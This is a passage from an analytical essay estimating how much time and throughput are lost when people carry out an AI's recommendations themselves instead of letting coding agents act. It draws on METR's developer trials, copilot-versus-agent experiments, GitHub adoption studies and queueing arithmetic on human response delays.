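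METR (2026) reported in February on a second experiment, which it had started in August 2025. By then many open-source developers were using coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ten developers returned from the original trial, and METR recruited 47 more, some of whom worked on smaller and newer projects. Together they contributed more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. As before, they described each task in advance, and METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on it.

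| | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers seem to have gone from losing time to saving it. Their new interval overlaps the original only between +2 and +9 percent, which suggests a real change, though six of the original 16 developers are missing from the new data. Both new intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

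METR calls the new results an unreliable signal, mainly because more of the developers it approached refused to do half their tasks without AI. The experiment therefore lost the people who expected most from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusing easier.

Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers who did take part said they hadn't submitted certain tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20. A few didn't finish all the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none.

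Most of these problems hide the cases where AI saves the most time, so METR thinks the true saving is probably larger than its estimates, though it is hard to say by how much. The refusals involved only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. The blogger TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimates that AI reduced working time by 6 percent across the whole sample and by 12 percent on tasks where the developers had forecast a large saving. The highest estimate for any one developer was 25 percent. If the withheld tasks were more like those with a large forecast saving, including them would have raised the average, but all these estimates are far below the 90 percent saving of the participant who described taking two hours instead of 20. Tasks with such extreme savings may never have entered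 the data.

Some developers also found it hard to say how long a task had taken when they had started an agent on it and worked on something else until the agent finished. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes many developers as now working this way.

Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes describing a task to an agent, works on another task for 40 minutes while the agent runs, and then spends 10 minutes checking the result. The task takes 20 minutes of the developer's attention and 60 minutes of elapsed time. If it would have taken an hour by hand, the measured saving is two thirds if the developer records attention time and zero if they record elapsed time. The choice hardly mattered in early 2025, when waits were short and a developer's active time was a reasonable measure of both. With agents that run for a long time, recording only one of the two isn't enough to measure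 what the agent saved.

Neither the original study nor the follow-up measures how much is lost when people carry out an AI's recommendations themselves, but the refusals in the follow-up may be a clue. Developers who turn down paid work on their own projects because they would have to do half of it without AI presumably think they would lose a lot. Many of them might also object to an AI that could only advise them, though that would be a much smaller sacrifice than having no AI at all.

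### What people report about themselves

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. It asked how much AI had changed the speed of their work and, separately, the value of what they produced.

The median answer for speed was a factor of 3, which would mean finishing the same tasks in a third of the time. For value, the median was between 1.4 and 2, depending on how METR worded the question. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher than the value figure, because when AI makes some tasks much faster, people do more of them, including ones they wouldn't have bothered with before. A researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may add little to the project.

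Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected the multiple to reach 2.5 by March 2027. The direction matches METR's experiments, but METR gives several reasons to doubt the size of the increase. Only about 2 percent of the people it emailed replied, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR also examined the seven people who had reported an increase of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could see finished work from two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

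The developers in the 2025 trial overestimated the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points. METR knows of no other study that has compared self-reports with measured times for the same people on the same work, so the best evidence of a gap between perceived and actual speed comes from 16 developers using early-2025 tools. Their results are a good reason to distrust self-reports, but they don't show how to correct them, and subtracting 40 points from every survey would be wrong.

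Records of the work avoid only some of these problems. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a language model reads transcripts of people working with agents and estimates how long the same tasks would have taken by hand. On 34 examples, its estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of human estimates. That may be good enough to notice a tenfold saving, but not to distinguish a saving of 20 percent from a loss of 20 percent. The human figures are also only estimates, because nobody did the tasks by hand.

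Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, applied a version of the method to the Codex agent's codebase. It warns that the results overstate the gain in productivity, because some of the code would have taken so much work to write by hand that nobody would have written it. Estimates of what is lost when people carry out an AI's recommendations have the same problem. Some of the work an agent does in a day would never be done if a person had to perform each step, so multiplying the number of steps by the minutes per step exaggerates the loss.

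### How to measure the cost of human execution

An organization that wants its own measurements can reuse most of METR's 2025 design, but it should change the conditions it compares. Both conditions should use the same model. In one, the AI can only propose actions and a person performs them. In the other, the AI acts and a person checks the result. Letting people choose their tools, as METR did, would make the difference between the conditions harder to measure.

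The tasks should be on a list, with a clear description of what counts as finished, before anyone knows which condition each will fall under. Each person forecasts how long every task will take, and a coin flip then assigns each task to a condition. The forecasts may be wrong about the benefits of AI, but they still help correct for difficulty. Abandoned tasks have to stay in the records, along with the reason, because dropping them would hide the worst results of either condition.

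The hardest part of such a trial may be getting people to follow their random assignments. Someone used to an agent may refuse to go back to copying commands, or may leave the most tedious tasks off the list. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay, and going back to giving everyone the same tasks. Fixed tasks would prevent people from withholding work, but would lose the realism that made the 2025 trial valuable. METR has also considered assigning each person to one condition for all their tasks. This makes it harder to avoid particular tasks, but people who dislike their condition can still drop out, and the results are less precise.

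For each task, the log should record attention time and elapsed time separately. The start and end times of each piece of the person's work are enough to calculate both and to show how long each proposal waited. If the person switches to another job during a wait, those minutes count toward the other job's attention time and both jobs' elapsed time. Reviewers should log their time as well, since an arrangement that saves the developer 20 minutes but adds 30 minutes of work for a reviewer increases total working time. Screen recordings of a sample of tasks are a useful check on the logs. Anyone labeling the recordings should mark the actions that a person performed because the AI proposed them, which METR's labels didn't do.

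It's worth asking people afterwards how much time they think they saved, but only to compare the answer with the log.

The number of tasks needed depends on how large the difference is. The width of METR's confidence interval shows how much working times varied in the 2025 trial after the correction for difficulty. If they vary as much elsewhere, the following numbers of tasks, split evenly between the two conditions, would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 percent significance level:

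| Attention time under human execution, relative to autonomous execution | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 2 times | about 25 |
| 1.5 times | about 75 |
| 1.2 times | about 360 |

These figures are rough, and small samples are riskier than the table suggests because one unusual person can distort the results. But if human execution doubles the work, as in the 20-step example, a small team could detect that in a few weeks. Detecting a 20 percent difference would take a larger experiment than METR's original trial.

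## Comparing copilots and agents on the same work

To measure the cost of human execution directly, an experiment must have people do the same kind of work with both a copilot and an agent, and few experiments have done this. The closest is probably *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), in which 20 participants, mostly students, used both GitHub Copilot and the agent OpenHands.

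### Twenty programmers, two tools

The experiment ran in April and May 2025. All the participants used Copilot at least once a week, and none had tried a coding agent. Three quarters had at least three years of professional programming experience. Each participant worked for 40 minutes with each tool, in random order, on the same type of task both times.

The three types of task were researching and analyzing data, adding a feature to existing software, and fixing a bug. One of the analysis tasks asked for a dataset of at least 50 home sales in Pearl City, Hawaii, and an estimate of the best time of year to sell. One of the feature tasks asked for a function that switches any chart in the plotting library Matplotlib to dark mode and back. For the analysis and bug-fixing tasks, the researchers picked problems that OpenHands had failed to solve on its own, so that the person would have something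 to contribute.

| | Copilot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved correctly | 25% | 60% |
| Attention time per solved task | 25.1 min | 12.5 min |
| Elapsed time per solved task | 25.1 min | 27.9 min |

The 35-percentage-point increase in correct solutions (p = 0.02) and the fall in attention time (p = 0.01) are both statistically significant. Participants solved both analysis tasks only when they had the agent, because collecting the data from the web by hand took too long.

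Human execution therefore took twice the attention time, the same ratio as in the invented 20-step job. The agent was slightly slower in Chen's experiment, though, whereas it finished the 20-step job 2.9 times as fast. Half of the elapsed time in the 20-step job went on proposals waiting for the person. Chen's participants had nothing to do but use Copilot, so its proposals hardly waited, while the agent spent more than 15 minutes per task on its own actions. The experiment is good evidence about attention time, but elapsed time would be very different for an engineer who leaves an advisor's proposals unread for an hour.

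### What the agent took over

The AI wrote most of the code in both conditions, and participants usually started by pasting the task description into the chat. The two conditions differed most in what happened before and after the AI wrote the code.

Running a project's code requires the right version of Python and the right supporting packages. With Copilot, participants could paste an error message into the chat and get advice, but they had to run the installation commands themselves. One said this took around eight minutes. With OpenHands, participants rarely mentioned the setup because the agent did it.

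Participants also always ran and tested the code themselves when they used Copilot. With the agent, they debugged mostly by judging results and describing faults. They tended to ask it to run the code and explain its changes, then told it what was still wrong. One participant, for example, pointed out that dark mode didn't seem to switch off again.

These are the steps that human execution adds to a job. The figure of eight minutes for setup comes from one participant, but if it were typical, setup alone would account for almost two thirds of the 12.6 minutes the agent saved per task.

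### Solved tasks per hour

The value of the saved attention depends on what people do while the agent works. Someone who does one task at a time and waits for the agent to finish solves slightly fewer tasks an hour with the agent (60 / 27.9 = 2.2) than with Copilot (60 / 25.1 = 2.4).

If they fill all the waiting time with other tasks, only their attention limits them, and they can finish 60 / 12.5 = 4.8 tasks an hour. Copilot stays at 2.4 because it leaves no gaps long enough to use.

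The figure of 4.8 tasks an hour is a maximum. Reaching it means keeping 27.9 / 12.5 = 2.2 tasks going on average, with one always ready when the person becomes free. In practice, tasks will sometimes wait for the person, as in the 20-step job, and at other times none will be ready. The person also needs a supply of tasks that don't interfere with each other, since two agents editing the same file can undo each other's work. Remembering where each task had got to takes attention too. If that adds five minutes per task, the maximum falls to 3.4 an hour, and if it adds 12.6 minutes, the advantage over Copilot disappears. Nobody in the experiment worked on several tasks at once, so it doesn't show how close people get to the maximum. Even at the maximum rate, finished work may have to wait for someone else to review it.

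All these rates leave out failed attempts, which matter a lot because 75 percent of attempts with Copilot failed, compared with 40 percent with the agent. The reported standard errors fit 20 attempts per tool, which would mean people solved 5 tasks with Copilot and 12 with the agent. If everyone who failed used the full 40 minutes, Copilot users spent about 145 minutes of elapsed time per solved task, and agent users about 55. That would make the agent 2.7 times as productive even for someone who does one task at a time. So the finding that the agent was no faster holds only for tasks that people solved.

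### How far to trust the result

With so few solved tasks, the averages are very uncertain. If the two conditions are treated as separate samples, the standard errors imply a gain in correct solutions of about 6 to 64 percentage points and a saving in attention time of roughly zero to 26 minutes. The paper's significance test gives a more certain result for attention time, presumably because it adjusts for which problem each person worked on, but adjusting for six problems is fragile with only about 17 solved tasks.

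Timing only the solved tasks also distorts the comparison, because people solved different tasks with each tool. The agent's average includes analysis tasks that nobody finished with Copilot. If these took longer than the others, the difference between the averages understates how much time the agent saves on a given task.

Chen and colleagues also measured effort differently in the two conditions, which is a more awkward problem. For Copilot, they counted the whole time from start to finish. For OpenHands, they added up the time between the agent's last action before each message from the participant and its first action afterwards. This includes reading the output and writing the next request, but not watching the agent work, which some participants did because they had nothing else to do. It also seems to leave out any final check of the result, since no message follows it. On the other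 hand, any break a participant took while the agent waited for a reply counted as effort. I would guess 12.5 minutes is somewhat too low, but it's hard to tell by how much.

 

The tools also differed in more than who performed the actions. OpenHands could browse the web and search the whole project, while Copilot had access to much less, and some participants had to explain things to it that the agent could find on its own. An advisor with permission to read the same files would have closed part of the gap between the tools. OpenHands ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, while Copilot users could choose between that and several other models. Copilot also had an agent mode that proposed edits and commands for the user to accept, although participants still ran their code by hand.

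Three of the four authors had ties to All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands. But they excluded analysis problems and bugs that OpenHands could already solve alone, so the choice of tasks hardly favored it.

The participants' inexperience with agents probably made the agent look worse than it would with practiced users, who are now much more common. According to Cursor, the company behind the code editor in METR's trial, its autocomplete users outnumbered its agent users about 2.5 to 1 in March 2025. Agent users have since come to outnumber autocomplete users 2 to 1.

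Someone who has to maintain the code later may need some of the saved minutes to work out what the agent did, and the recorded times don't include this. Fifty-five percent of participants said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, though this result falls just short of significance (p = 0.07). One asked the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and another complained that the agent had created ten files with over a thousand lines each. Participants found the agent less mentally demanding, but many would still rather keep using Copilot.

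### A test outside programming

*Beyond Chat and Clicks* (Hao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares an advisor and an agent from the same product, OpenAI's web browser ChatGPT Atlas. The eight tasks, such as finding the most fuel-efficient car in a dataset, involved unfamiliar data tools on the web. Twelve people each did four of the tasks with advice from a chat panel beside the page. The browser's agent did all eight tasks alone, six times each.

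People following the chat took 241.5 seconds per task on average and got 91.7 percent right. The agent was significantly faster but got only 79.2 percent right. People following the chat made 4 mistakes in 48 attempts and the agent made 10 in 48, which is too few to be sure that the agent was less accurate.

This is the opposite of the result in the programming experiment, where the agent improved accuracy but saved no elapsed time. A likely reason is that Chen's participants supervised and corrected the agent, while nobody supervised the browser agent. Checking its answers would have used up some of the time it saved. The people in the browser study also had to think aloud, which probably slowed them down.

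They spent much of their time turning written advice into clicks. The chat would sensibly suggest sorting the cars by miles per gallon, but people couldn't find the small, unlabeled sort icon. People took 181.7 seconds, a quarter less, with a third tool that the researchers built to give guidance on the page itself. So part of the cost of human execution comes from how people receive the advice.

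### Projects that adopted agents

Experiments of an hour or two can't show what happens over months. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, followed open-source projects on GitHub before and after they began to use agents. The researchers dated each project's adoption to the month of its first agent-written pull request, a proposed change that someone has to accept before it becomes part of the project. They separated projects that had already used an AI code editor from those that hadn't.

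Comparing each project only with its own past would give the agent credit for growth that would have happened anyway. The researchers therefore matched adopters with up to three projects that used the same main programming language and had a similar history of activity. In its simplest form, the estimate is

$$\text{effect} = \left(\log Y^{A}_{\text{after}} - \log Y^{A}_{\text{before}}\right) - \left(\log Y^{C}_{\text{after}} - \log Y^{C}_{\text{before}}\right)$$

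where $Y$ is an outcome such as the number of commits per month, $A$ stands for the adopters and $C$ for the comparison projects. A commit is a saved set of changes to the code. If adopters went from 100 commits a month to 150 while the comparison projects went from 100 to 110, the estimated effect would be 1.5 / 1.1, or an increase of 36 percent. The actual calculation is more elaborate because projects adopted agents in different months.

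| Change after adopting an agent | No AI editor before (401 projects) | AI editor before (117 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +3% (not significant) |
| Lines of code added | +77% | −6% (not significant) |
| Warnings from automatic code analysis | +18% | +19% (not significant) |
| Code complexity | +35% | +43% |

The projects that already had an AI editor are more relevant, because they come closest to moving from an advisor to an agent. The 95 percent interval for the change in their commits runs from about −14 to +23 percent. A moderate gain is therefore still possible, so we can't conclude that these projects had lost little output by having people carry out the AI's suggestions.

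The comparison also relies on an imperfect measure of earlier AI use. Agarwal and colleagues looked for configuration files from Cursor, Copilot and Windsurf, all of which offered agents by then. Some projects with these files may have been using agents inside the editor long before an agent opened a pull request. Other projects may have used Copilot's autocomplete without leaving a configuration file, which would have put them in the wrong group.

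Matching cannot separate the effect of an agent from the effect of whatever led a project to adopt it. A maintainer who plans a big push on a project may start using an agent in the same month, and commits would have risen somewhat even without the agent. The study also included only adopters with at least ten agent-written pull requests, which leaves out projects that tried an agent and gave up. The two groups of projects were very different too. Those with an AI editor averaged about 8,100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, against 1,500 for the others, and popular projects may simply review changes more carefully.

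The rise in complexity matters because complicated code is harder to change later. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in projects that adopted Cursor, growing complexity and code warnings were a major factor in a later slowdown. But in Agarwal's data, complexity in the projects with an AI editor was already unusually high two months before they adopted an agent, so the agent can't have caused all of it.

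### Larger studies of developers and companies

Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied organizations that were already using Cursor when Cursor made its agent the default mode. Schulz (2025) summarizes the results in *The productivity impact of coding agents*. Merged pull requests, meaning those a project accepted, rose by 39 percent relative to organizations that didn't use Cursor. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't change significantly. The average size of a pull request didn't either, so the increase doesn't seem to come from splitting work into smaller pieces.

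This is close to a move from copilot to agent within one product. But Schulz is Cursor's president, and according to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025), the estimate compares 24 organizations with only 8 others. Any better models released in the same months would also have helped Cursor's users.

Murphy-Hill (2026) reports a smaller gain at Microsoft, which gave its engineers the command-line agents Claude Code and Copilot CLI in early 2026. Among tens of thousands of engineers, those who adopted the agents merged roughly 24 percent more pull requests. Most of them presumably already had a copilot.

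*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the most detailed breakdown, combining public GitHub activity with Microsoft's usage records for more than 100,000 developers. It matches each adopter with a developer who was similarly active in the same week one year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI now may be using it privately.

Autocomplete raised commits by 40 percent. Adding agents that work while the developer watches and approves brought the total increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that complete whole tasks alone brought it to 180 percent. The supervised agents therefore raised commits by about 71 percent over autocomplete alone (2.4 / 1.4), and the unsupervised agents raised them by another 17 percent (2.8 / 2.4). If commits are a fair measure, developers gained much more from no longer performing the actions themselves than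 from no longer supervising them.

Part of that first jump must come from better models, since autocomplete dates from 2022 and the supervised agents from 2025. The gains are also much smaller when measured in finished software. Autocomplete raised the number of releases, the versions that developers package for users, by 10 percent, and supervised agents raised it by 20 percent. As MIT Sloan explains, the researchers didn't estimate the unsupervised agents' effect on releases, since these agents can't release software directly.

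Gains of 24 or 39 percent in merged work can be consistent with an agent that halves attention time, because the agent may take over only some of a developer's tasks. If those tasks fill 40 percent of the developer's week and the agent halves the attention they need, Amdahl's law gives a speed-up of 1 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 1.25. The 40 percent is only an illustration, but an organization shouldn't expect its total output to double just because one kind of task takes half the attention.

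### Work per day in the Codex repository

If developers run several agents at once, some developers should finish more in a day than one person could do by hand. Epoch AI looked for this among 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public repository for its Codex agent. Three AI models read each merged pull request and estimated how many hours an experienced engineer would need to make the same change without AI. Epoch took the median estimate and added up the hours for each contributor on each day they worked.

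| Quarter | Contributor-days | 12 hours or more | 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (partial) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (partial) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

By the second quarter of 2026, about one working day in 12 produced changes estimated to take at least 24 hours of unassisted work. Nobody could do that much by hand in a day, so agents must be doing much of the work if the estimates are roughly right. But on three quarters of days, the estimate was still under 12 hours.

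The estimates are uncertain. The AI models ranked the changes similarly by size, but for a typical pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch also had to guess how the work on a change that took several days was spread across those days. The data has no comparison with copilots, so it can't show how much of the increase came from letting the AI act rather than from better models or longer hours.

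### How to run a fair comparison

None of these studies changes only who performs the actions. The simplest way to do that is to switch off one coding agent's ability to edit files and run commands, while letting it read everything it could read before. This keeps both the model and the harness (the software that gives a model its tools and runs its actions) the same. *Harness or Model?* (2026) found that coding runs took about 50 percent longer, at the median, in a general-purpose harness than in the models' own harnesses. Someone comparing two products could easily mistake a difference like this for the effect of autonomy.

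A third condition, in which the AI acts only after the person clicks to approve, would separate the effect of having people carry out the actions from the effect of requiring their approval.

The tasks should include some that the agent can usually finish alone and some that it can't, in roughly the proportions of the organization's real work. Chen chose problems the agent had failed to solve, which made sense for studying collaboration but left out the jobs on which autonomous execution should save the most.

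Both conditions should also be held to the same quality standard. Someone who doesn't know how a result was produced should judge it, and the measured time should include any repairs needed for it to pass. It also helps to check when the agent stops. In *Harness or Model?*, 22 of 81 runs that hit the 20-minute limit had already produced a correct solution, so a time limit can cause a finished job to be recorded as a failure, or a fast job as a slow one.

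Finally, people should be free to work on several tasks at once, since much of an agent's advantage depends on it. If researchers randomize each task separately, a person may have an agent running on one task while typing commands for another, which splits their attention between the two conditions. It is better to randomize whole days. The person gets a long queue of tasks in the morning and works under one arrangement all day, and the researchers count the tasks that pass. Unfinished tasks should carry over to the next day under the same arrangement, or long jobs will drop out of the results. Comparing days takes longer than comparing tasks because each day provides only one measurement, but it measures throughput directly instead of inferring it from the time per task.

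## Measuring delay when every step waits for a person

Waiting for the person takes up half of the 20-step job, but the five-minute wait per step was a guess. An idle engineer may start within seconds and one in a meeting may take an hour, so anyone estimating elapsed time for a real workplace has to measure the wait.

### The parts of the delay

After an advisor makes a recommendation, the person has to notice it, finish other work, read it, decide whether to follow it, perform the action and report the result. The table divides the example's nine minutes per step (five of waiting and four of work) among these parts.

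| Part | Example | How to log it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 2 min | From the recommendation's time stamp until the person first opens it |
| Finishing other work | 3 min | From then until the person clicks a Start button |
| Reading | 1 min | From Start until the person has read the recommendation |
| Deciding | 30 sec | From then until the first command, or a refusal |
| Acting | 2 min | From the first command until the last one finishes, using the server's own records |
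| Reporting back | 30 sec | From then until the AI receives the result |

Latency ends after 8.5 minutes, when the person has performed the action. The half minute after that still delays the next recommendation, because the AI can't make it until it has the result.

Software can record most of these times automatically. The Start button is worth adding because, without it, time someone spends answering email after opening a proposal would be counted as reading time. Reading and deciding usually have no visible event between them, so it's easiest to log them together and ask people to mark the boundary in a small sample. The time a command takes to run by itself isn't part of the delay from human execution, but if the person doesn't notice until an hour after it finishes, that hour counts as reporting time.

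Existing chat transcripts are easier to obtain, but they combine all six parts into one gap between messages. METR used the messages people typed to estimate how long they had spent working with Claude Code. An agent can start other agents, and the instructions it writes for them may look just like messages from a person. METR checked 100 messages from its most advanced user and found no obvious mistakes of this kind. In a study of waiting times, such mistakes would make people seem to reply almost instantly.

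Individual waits are also worth recording, since a few long ones can account for most of the delay. If nine proposals in ten wait one minute and the tenth waits 41, the median wait is one minute but the average is five. In a 20-step job, two long waits would then account for 82 of the 100 minutes of waiting, and hurrying the person through the other 18 steps would save at most 18 minutes.

### Waiting for a busy person

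The wait grows much faster than the person's workload, as the standard formula for a queue with a single server (here, the person) shows. Let $S$ be the average time in minutes the person spends on each request, $\lambda$ the average number of requests that arrive per minute, and $\rho = \lambda S$ the fraction of the time the person is busy.

A new request has to wait for all the requests ahead of it. If there are $N$ of these on average, the average wait is $W = NS$. Little's law, a basic result about queues, states that the average number of requests present equals the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one stays, so $N = \lambda(W + S)$. Combining the two gives $W = \rho(W + S)$, and therefore

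$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,S$$

A request waits for one service time on average if the person is busy 50 percent of the time, and for nine service times if the person is busy 90 percent of the time. The following figures are for the four-minute actions of the 20-step job.

| Share of time the person is busy | Average wait per step | Elapsed time for the job |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 min | 2.1 hours |
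| 50% | 4 min | 3 hours |
| 80% | 16 min | 7 hours |
| 90% | 36 min | 13.7 hours |
| 95% | 76 min | 27 hours |

In every row, the person spends 80 minutes working on the job. The original five-minute wait corresponds to someone who is busy about 56 percent of the time. A manager who raises the person's workload from 80 to 90 percent gets an eighth more work out of them, but the job takes almost twice as long.

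The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, that the person handles them in order, and that most are short but a few are long. If every request took exactly four minutes, the waits would be half as long. Meetings make the waits longer. Someone who spends half their time in one-hour meetings and is otherwise free is also 50 percent busy, but a proposal has an even chance of arriving during a meeting, which then has 30 minutes left on average, so the average wait is 15 minutes instead of four.

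The formula also assumes that requests keep arriving however long the queue gets. This overstates the wait if one person works with only a few advisors, because an advisor that needs each result before continuing sends no new requests while it waits. With ten such advisors, the person can still carry out only 15 actions an hour, so each advisor gets one action every 40 minutes, and its proposal waits for 35 of those minutes. Adding an eleventh advisor would lengthen every wait by four minutes without getting any more done.

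### Nights and weekends

Someone who works from nine to five on weekdays is away for 128 of the 168 hours in a week. A recommendation that arrives at a random moment waits 15 hours on average, even if the person answers instantly during working hours. Weekends account for four fifths of that average wait, because a recommendation that arrives on a Friday evening waits more than 60 hours.

If the 20-step job begins at 3 p.m. on a Tuesday and each step takes ten minutes, the person finishes 12 steps by 5 p.m. and the other eight by 10:20 the next morning. That is 19 hours and 20 minutes for three hours and 20 minutes of work. If the job begins at the same time on a Friday, it ends on Monday, more than 67 hours later. An agent that starts at 3 p.m. finishes by 3:30, and the person finishes checking its work by 4:10.

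An agent's job can also be delayed overnight. If it starts at 4:30 p.m., the check has to wait until morning. But this happens at most once per job if the person checks only at the end, while a long job that a person carries out stops every evening.

A company can pay people to cover the nights. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes at least 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks (168 / 40), before allowing for holidays and illness. If the advisor makes two recommendations a night, the company pays a lot of salary for very little work.

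### When delay matters

The cost formula assigns the same cost, $d$, to every minute of elapsed time. This is reasonable for a slow server that loses customers at a steady rate, but for some work a minute of delay costs almost nothing until a deadline, and may then cost a great deal. If an advisor recommends next year's budget in October and the budget takes effect in January, it makes no difference whether the manager reads the recommendation that day or two weeks later.

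In other work, a recommendation loses value quickly. If it loses half its value every $\tau$ minutes, the fraction left after a delay of $t$ minutes is

$$2^{-t/\tau}$$

If the value has a half-life of ten minutes, the 8.5 minutes of latency in the example reduce it by about 45 percent. A trading opportunity that lasts for seconds would be worth nothing by then.

During a cyberattack, a delay adds to the damage. Suppose an attacker is copying a customer database at one gigabyte a minute, and the right response is to disconnect the server. If an advisor takes a minute to recommend this and another 8.5 minutes pass before a person does it, the attacker copies 9.5 gigabytes. An agent that disconnects the server after a minute and a half limits the loss to 1.5 gigabytes. People can be much faster if they have nothing else to do and have practiced the response, as pilots do with collision warnings,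 but few organizations can keep someone that ready for every system they run.

The average wait is enough to estimate the damage from an attack that does the same harm every minute, but not the loss when a recommendation's value decays exponentially. With a half-life of ten minutes, a steady five-minute wait destroys 29 percent of the value. If nine recommendations in ten wait one minute and the tenth waits 41, the average is still five minutes but the loss is only 15 percent, because the tenth loses most of its value early and the rest of its wait does little further harm.

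Delay also adds up when each recommendation depends on the result of the previous one, as is usually the case when repairing a server, tuning a machine learning model or looking for the cause of a bug. Even if each slow answer does little harm by itself, a hundred of them can turn an afternoon's work into a week's.

### How many rounds fit into a day

In the 20-step example, a round takes ten minutes when a person acts and one and a half minutes when an agent does. The table shows how many rounds fit into a day. In the lower rows, each action also starts a process, such as a test or a training run, that takes the same time whether a person or an agent started it.

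| Length of the process | Human execution, 8 hours | Agent, 8 hours | Agent, 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 320 | 960 |
| 10 minutes | 24 | 42 | 125 |
| 2 hours | about 4 | about 4 | about 12 |

When there is no process to wait for, the agent completes 20 times as many rounds as a person in a day, and 28 times as many in a week because it also works at weekends. When the process takes two hours, the agent's faster actions hardly matter, and almost all of its advantage comes from working at night.

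These figures are upper limits for the agent, because nobody checks its work. If it has to stop after every 20 rounds for a 40-minute check, it completes about 137 rounds in an eight-hour day, still almost three times as many as when a person carries out the steps. At night, however, it would finish one batch of 20 and then wait until morning.

The number of rounds limits how much the AI can learn as well as how much it gets done, because it can't use a result it doesn't have yet. To illustrate Branwen's argument about the value of testing one's own guesses, suppose an AI is looking for the best of 960 settings and can't guess which ones are promising. An agent can try all of them in a day, while an advisor needs 20 working days. An advisor with only a day has to recommend the best of the 48 settings tested so far.

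Good reasoning can make up for much of this delay. Suppose one of 1,024 successive changes to a program made it slow. Testing the version halfway through shows which half contains the fault, so repeated halving finds it in ten rounds. That takes 100 minutes when a person runs each test and 15 when an agent does. The agent is faster by the same ratio as before, but the difference is only 85 minutes.

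An advisor can also ask for several tests at once. With three tests per round, each round narrows the search to a quarter of what remained, so five rounds are enough. But the advisor has to choose all three tests before seeing any results, and the search takes 15 tests instead of ten. If each test takes four minutes of the person's time and each round includes a five-minute wait, elapsed time falls only from 100 minutes to 90, while attention time rises from 40 minutes to 60. If the wait is 36 minutes, elapsed time falls from 410 minutes to 245. Batching tests is worthwhile mainly when the person is slow to respond.

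### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, published by the company, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report that by August 2026 Anthropic's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. They conclude that the faster pace "makes human attention the bottleneck for agent output".

Interactive Claude sessions reportedly spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for a person, which is the figure most directly relevant to delay. It isn't among the key findings on Anthropic's own page, and press accounts differ on what it measures. Quiroz-Gutierrez's *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (2026), Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* and Dominguez's *The Agent Workforce Kit* (2026) all give it as a share of the sessions' elapsed time. But the summary that accompanies Quiroz-Gutierrez's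 article gives it as 80 percent of session *delays*, which would be a much weaker finding. If delays took up a quarter of a session, waiting for people would take up only a fifth of it. The share of elapsed time is more likely to be right, since all three accounts give it.

Even so, it isn't clear how the figure accounts for sessions left open. If an agent works for an hour, waits an hour for replies and then sits idle for three hours because its user went home without closing the session, it has also been idle for 80 percent of the time, but faster replies would have saved only one hour.

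The figures are also self-reported. Anthropic sells Claude and was preparing to go public, so it had an interest in showing how much its agents can do. Its employees probably run more agents at once than most people. Financial Express reports an estimate that someone in engineering or research would need 424 hours a week to read everything their interactive sessions produce, when a week has only 168. The estimate for finance and accounting is 43 hours. The median employee spends 20 percent more time in meetings than a year earlier, which probably makes agents wait longer.

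More importantly, the study is about agents that wait for replies, not advisors that wait for someone to perform each action. Agents can complete many actions between replies. Anthropic reported that, with its 2025 models, the number of actions Claude Code completed before it needed human input rose from about 10 to about 20 in six months. As a hypothetical example, an agent that spends one minute on 20 actions and then waits four minutes for a reply is idle 80 percent of the time. If it waited four minutes after each action, it would be idle almost 99 percent of the time. Replies to simpler requests might come faster, but a pure advisor at Anthropic would presumably spend even more of its time waiting than the agents do.

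Some of this idle time is unavoidable, because people need time to read and think. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, participants had nothing to do but work with the agent, yet it still spent 12.5 of the 27.9 minutes per solved task (45 percent) waiting for them. If Anthropic's employees needed about as long to read and reply, the agent would wait roughly 0.8 minutes for every minute it worked, rather than the four minutes it waits at 80 percent idle. Most of the waiting would then come from people being busy elsewhere, but this is only a rough guess because the two groups and their tasks are so different.

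### How often agents stop for people

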